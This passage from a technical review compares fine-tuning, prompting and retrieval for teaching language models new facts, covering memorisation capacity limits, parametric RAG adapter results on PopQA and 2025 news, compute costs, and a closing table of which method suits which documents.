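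Prompting's advantage over fine-tuning has limits. For its largest datasets, the DeepMind team gave the model only an eighth of the documents at a time, partly because accuracy fell as the prompt grew longer. The team also gave fine-tuning much of this advantage. They put the whole dataset in a model's prompt, asked it to write out reversals and other conclusions, and added this text to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then matched prompting on the reversed celebrity questions and often beat it on the nonsense world. This is the same remedy as EntiGraph's, tested where the model could not have known any of the facts beforehand.

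Training on each sentence of a document as a separate example also helped a lot on some of the datasets, probably because it stopped the model from tying facts to the sentences around them. But it made results worse on the original documents about the nonsense world, without the added conclusions.

### Looking up facts without storing them

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* that the number of facts a model can memorise is limited by its number of parameters, while a model that can query a database has no such limit.

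A counting argument gives a limit of this kind. Suppose there are N facts, each with V equally possible values. There are V^N possible sets of facts, and the model needs a different setting of its weights for each. With P parameters of b bits, it has at most 2^(bP) settings, so:

$$P \ge \frac{N \log_2 V}{b}$$

Storing which of 300 universities each of 100,000 people attended takes about 823,000 bits. That requires at least 51,000 parameters with 16-bit weights, or about 410,000 at the 2 bits per parameter that models reach in practice.

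A model with a database needs to learn only how to query it. For the question "Where was Kim Perial born?", it writes a query for Kim Perial's birthplace, receives "United Kingdom" and copies it into the answer. The proof constructs a transformer that does this and whose size does not depend on the number of people in the database.

In slides on this work, Odonnat (2026) reports experiments with models that memorise facts and models that look them up in a database. The model size needed to memorise 95% of the facts grew in proportion to their number, up to about 100,000 facts. The size needed to look them up stopped growing beyond a certain number of facts. Even models trained to use the database memorised the answers when it was small, and they learned the general rule for writing queries only when there were more facts. When the team fine-tuned models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters,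 memorising thousands of facts took many more training steps than learning to query. It also lowered the models' scores on a common-sense test, while learning to query barely changed them.

The proof assumes a database that returns exactly the right value for a name and an attribute. Searching a collection of manuals is much less reliable, so the theorem does not show that retrieval will work on them. It also has little bearing on small corpora, which fill only a tiny share of a model's capacity. The capacity limit matters for an organisation with a very large archive, which can't overcome it with better training text.

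### The case for training

Wu, Wu and Zou argue that good fine-tuning would still be an attractive alternative to retrieval. Retrieved text adds to the cost of every question, it has to fit in the prompt, and models often answer wrongly even when the right passage is there. Supporters of training add that some questions can't be answered from a single passage. Identifying the faults customers report most often, for example, requires reading every report, which a search that returns four chunks can't do. They also expect a trained model to connect facts from different documents, because it holds all of them at once.

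The argument about questions on a whole corpus is plausible but barely tested, since none of the four comparisons included such questions. The EntiGraph model offers some support, as it could compare one author's views in two separate articles. But the fine-tuned models in *FineTuneBench* were no better than before at comparing two of the invented people (for instance, "Is Zihipel heavier than Tobameqem?"), even though they had memorised both weights. The difference probably comes from the training text. O'Neill and colleagues found that their model applied and combined facts more accurately after varied examples than after repeated statements. A corpus of up to about a million tokens can instead be put entirely in the prompt of a model that accepts that much text, though models use very long prompts less reliably.

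Training can help when a search misses the right passage, because the model may still know the answer. This could be one reason EntiGraph with retrieval beat retrieval alone, though by only about two points.

Training uses less computation than retrieval only when there are many questions. Training Llama 3 on EntiGraph's text meant processing about a billion tokens, and training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it. Retrieving four chunks of 1,000 tokens adds 4,000 tokens of reading to each question. The training run therefore used about as much computation as adding retrieved text to 750,000 questions, not counting the computation used to generate the training text. A help desk with 1,000 questions a day would take about two years to reach that number, and its manuals would probably have changed by then. Speed is a better reason to train, since a trained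 model can start answering without a search or a long prompt.

### Turning retrieved passages into weights

Some researchers have tried to combine the two methods. In parametric RAG, the system prepares a small low-rank adapter for every passage in advance. For each question, it searches for passages as usual, but adds their adapters to the model's weights instead of putting the text in the prompt:

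$$\theta' = \theta + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Delta\theta_i$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and Δθᵢ for the adapter made from the i-th retrieved passage. The prompt stays short, and the facts enter through the feed-forward layers. The method's developers reported that it beat ordinary retrieval on questions that need several facts.

Tang, Ni and colleagues suspected that the scoring had produced this result. The earlier tests used F1, which lowers the score for every extra word. One question was what the singer Tamar Braxton had fractured in an accident. The model with adapters answered "her nose" and scored 1.0. The model with the text in its prompt answered that she had fractured her nose and lost some teeth, and scored 0.33, although both answers were right. The team therefore had another model judge whether each answer was correct.

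They tested the method on 300 questions from PopQA, with three Wikipedia passages from a BM25 search. They also wrote 600 questions about news articles from 2025, which the models could not have seen, and supplied the right passages for these. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the news, it covers only the 300 questions about single facts.

| Model and questions | No passages | Passages as adapters | Passages in the prompt | Both |
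|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, PopQA | 10.7 | 23.3 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, PopQA | 13.0 | 21.3 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, PopQA | 18.0 | 31.3 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, 2025 news | 9.7 | 13.0 | 71.7 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, 2025 news | 5.7 | 7.3 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, 2025 news | 13.7 | 21.7 | 74.0 | 80.0 |

On PopQA, the two small models gained at most about a third as much from the adapters as from the text. The gap looks much smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, but mainly because that model used the passages less well than the small ones did, which the paper does not explain. On the news, where no model could rely on older knowledge, the adapters provided only 3 to 13% of the gain from the text.

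These adapters were trained on very little text. The team followed the original recipe, in which a model writes one paraphrase and three questions with answers for each passage, and each adapter trains on them for one pass. Studies that succeeded in teaching a model the contents of documents used hundreds of times as much text per fact. The results are therefore stronger evidence against adapters trained on so little text than against training in general. A faster version, in which a separate network produces the adapter directly from the passage, did no better on average than giving the model no passages.

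Combining adapters with text worked best on the news, by about six points. With the right passages for HotpotQA, the combination raised the larger Qwen model's score from 67.3% with text alone to 80.7%. Part of that gain came from practice at answering questions from passages. A single general adapter, trained on a sample of all the practice questions, raised the text-only score to 73.0%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the general adapter raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 28.3% to 47.3%, above the 40.0% it reached with passage adapters and text. An organisation could get some of the benefit by training its model once to read passages well, without storing an adapter for each passage.

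The combination also made models more likely to follow a passage that contradicted what they had learned in pretraining, but it does not help when the search fails, because the search also determines which adapters to load.

### Which method suits which documents

The table matches the main conditions an organisation might face with the method that has the better evidence.

| Condition | Method the evidence favours | Basis |
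|---|---|---|
| A handful of short documents | The whole text in the prompt | The original models did best with the right document in front of them |
| Hundreds of documents | Retrieval, with whole documents where they are short | Training on many varied rewrites came close in one study of 117 articles |
| A very large archive | Retrieval | The parameters needed for memorising grow with the number of facts |
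| Documents that change often | Retrieval | The best fine-tuned model used updated function names in 18% of coding tasks |
| Documents that rarely change | Retrieval, with training on varied text as a possible addition | EntiGraph with retrieval beat retrieval alone by about two points |
| Questions about one stated fact | Retrieval | It won clearly in tests on events after the training cutoff |
| Questions that combine a few passages | Retrieval, plus training the model to use passages | The right passages more than tripled HotpotQA accuracy, but search errors cost most of the gain |
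| Questions about the whole corpus | Unsettled; training on varied text or a very long prompt | No direct comparison |
| Many questions unrelated to the documents | Retrieval only when the documents are relevant | Irrelevant articles lowered accuracy on general tests |
| Up to several hundred thousand questions | Retrieval | Rough estimate of computing cost |
| Millions of questions about stable documents | Training on varied text, if some loss of accuracy is acceptable | The same estimate, with no direct test |
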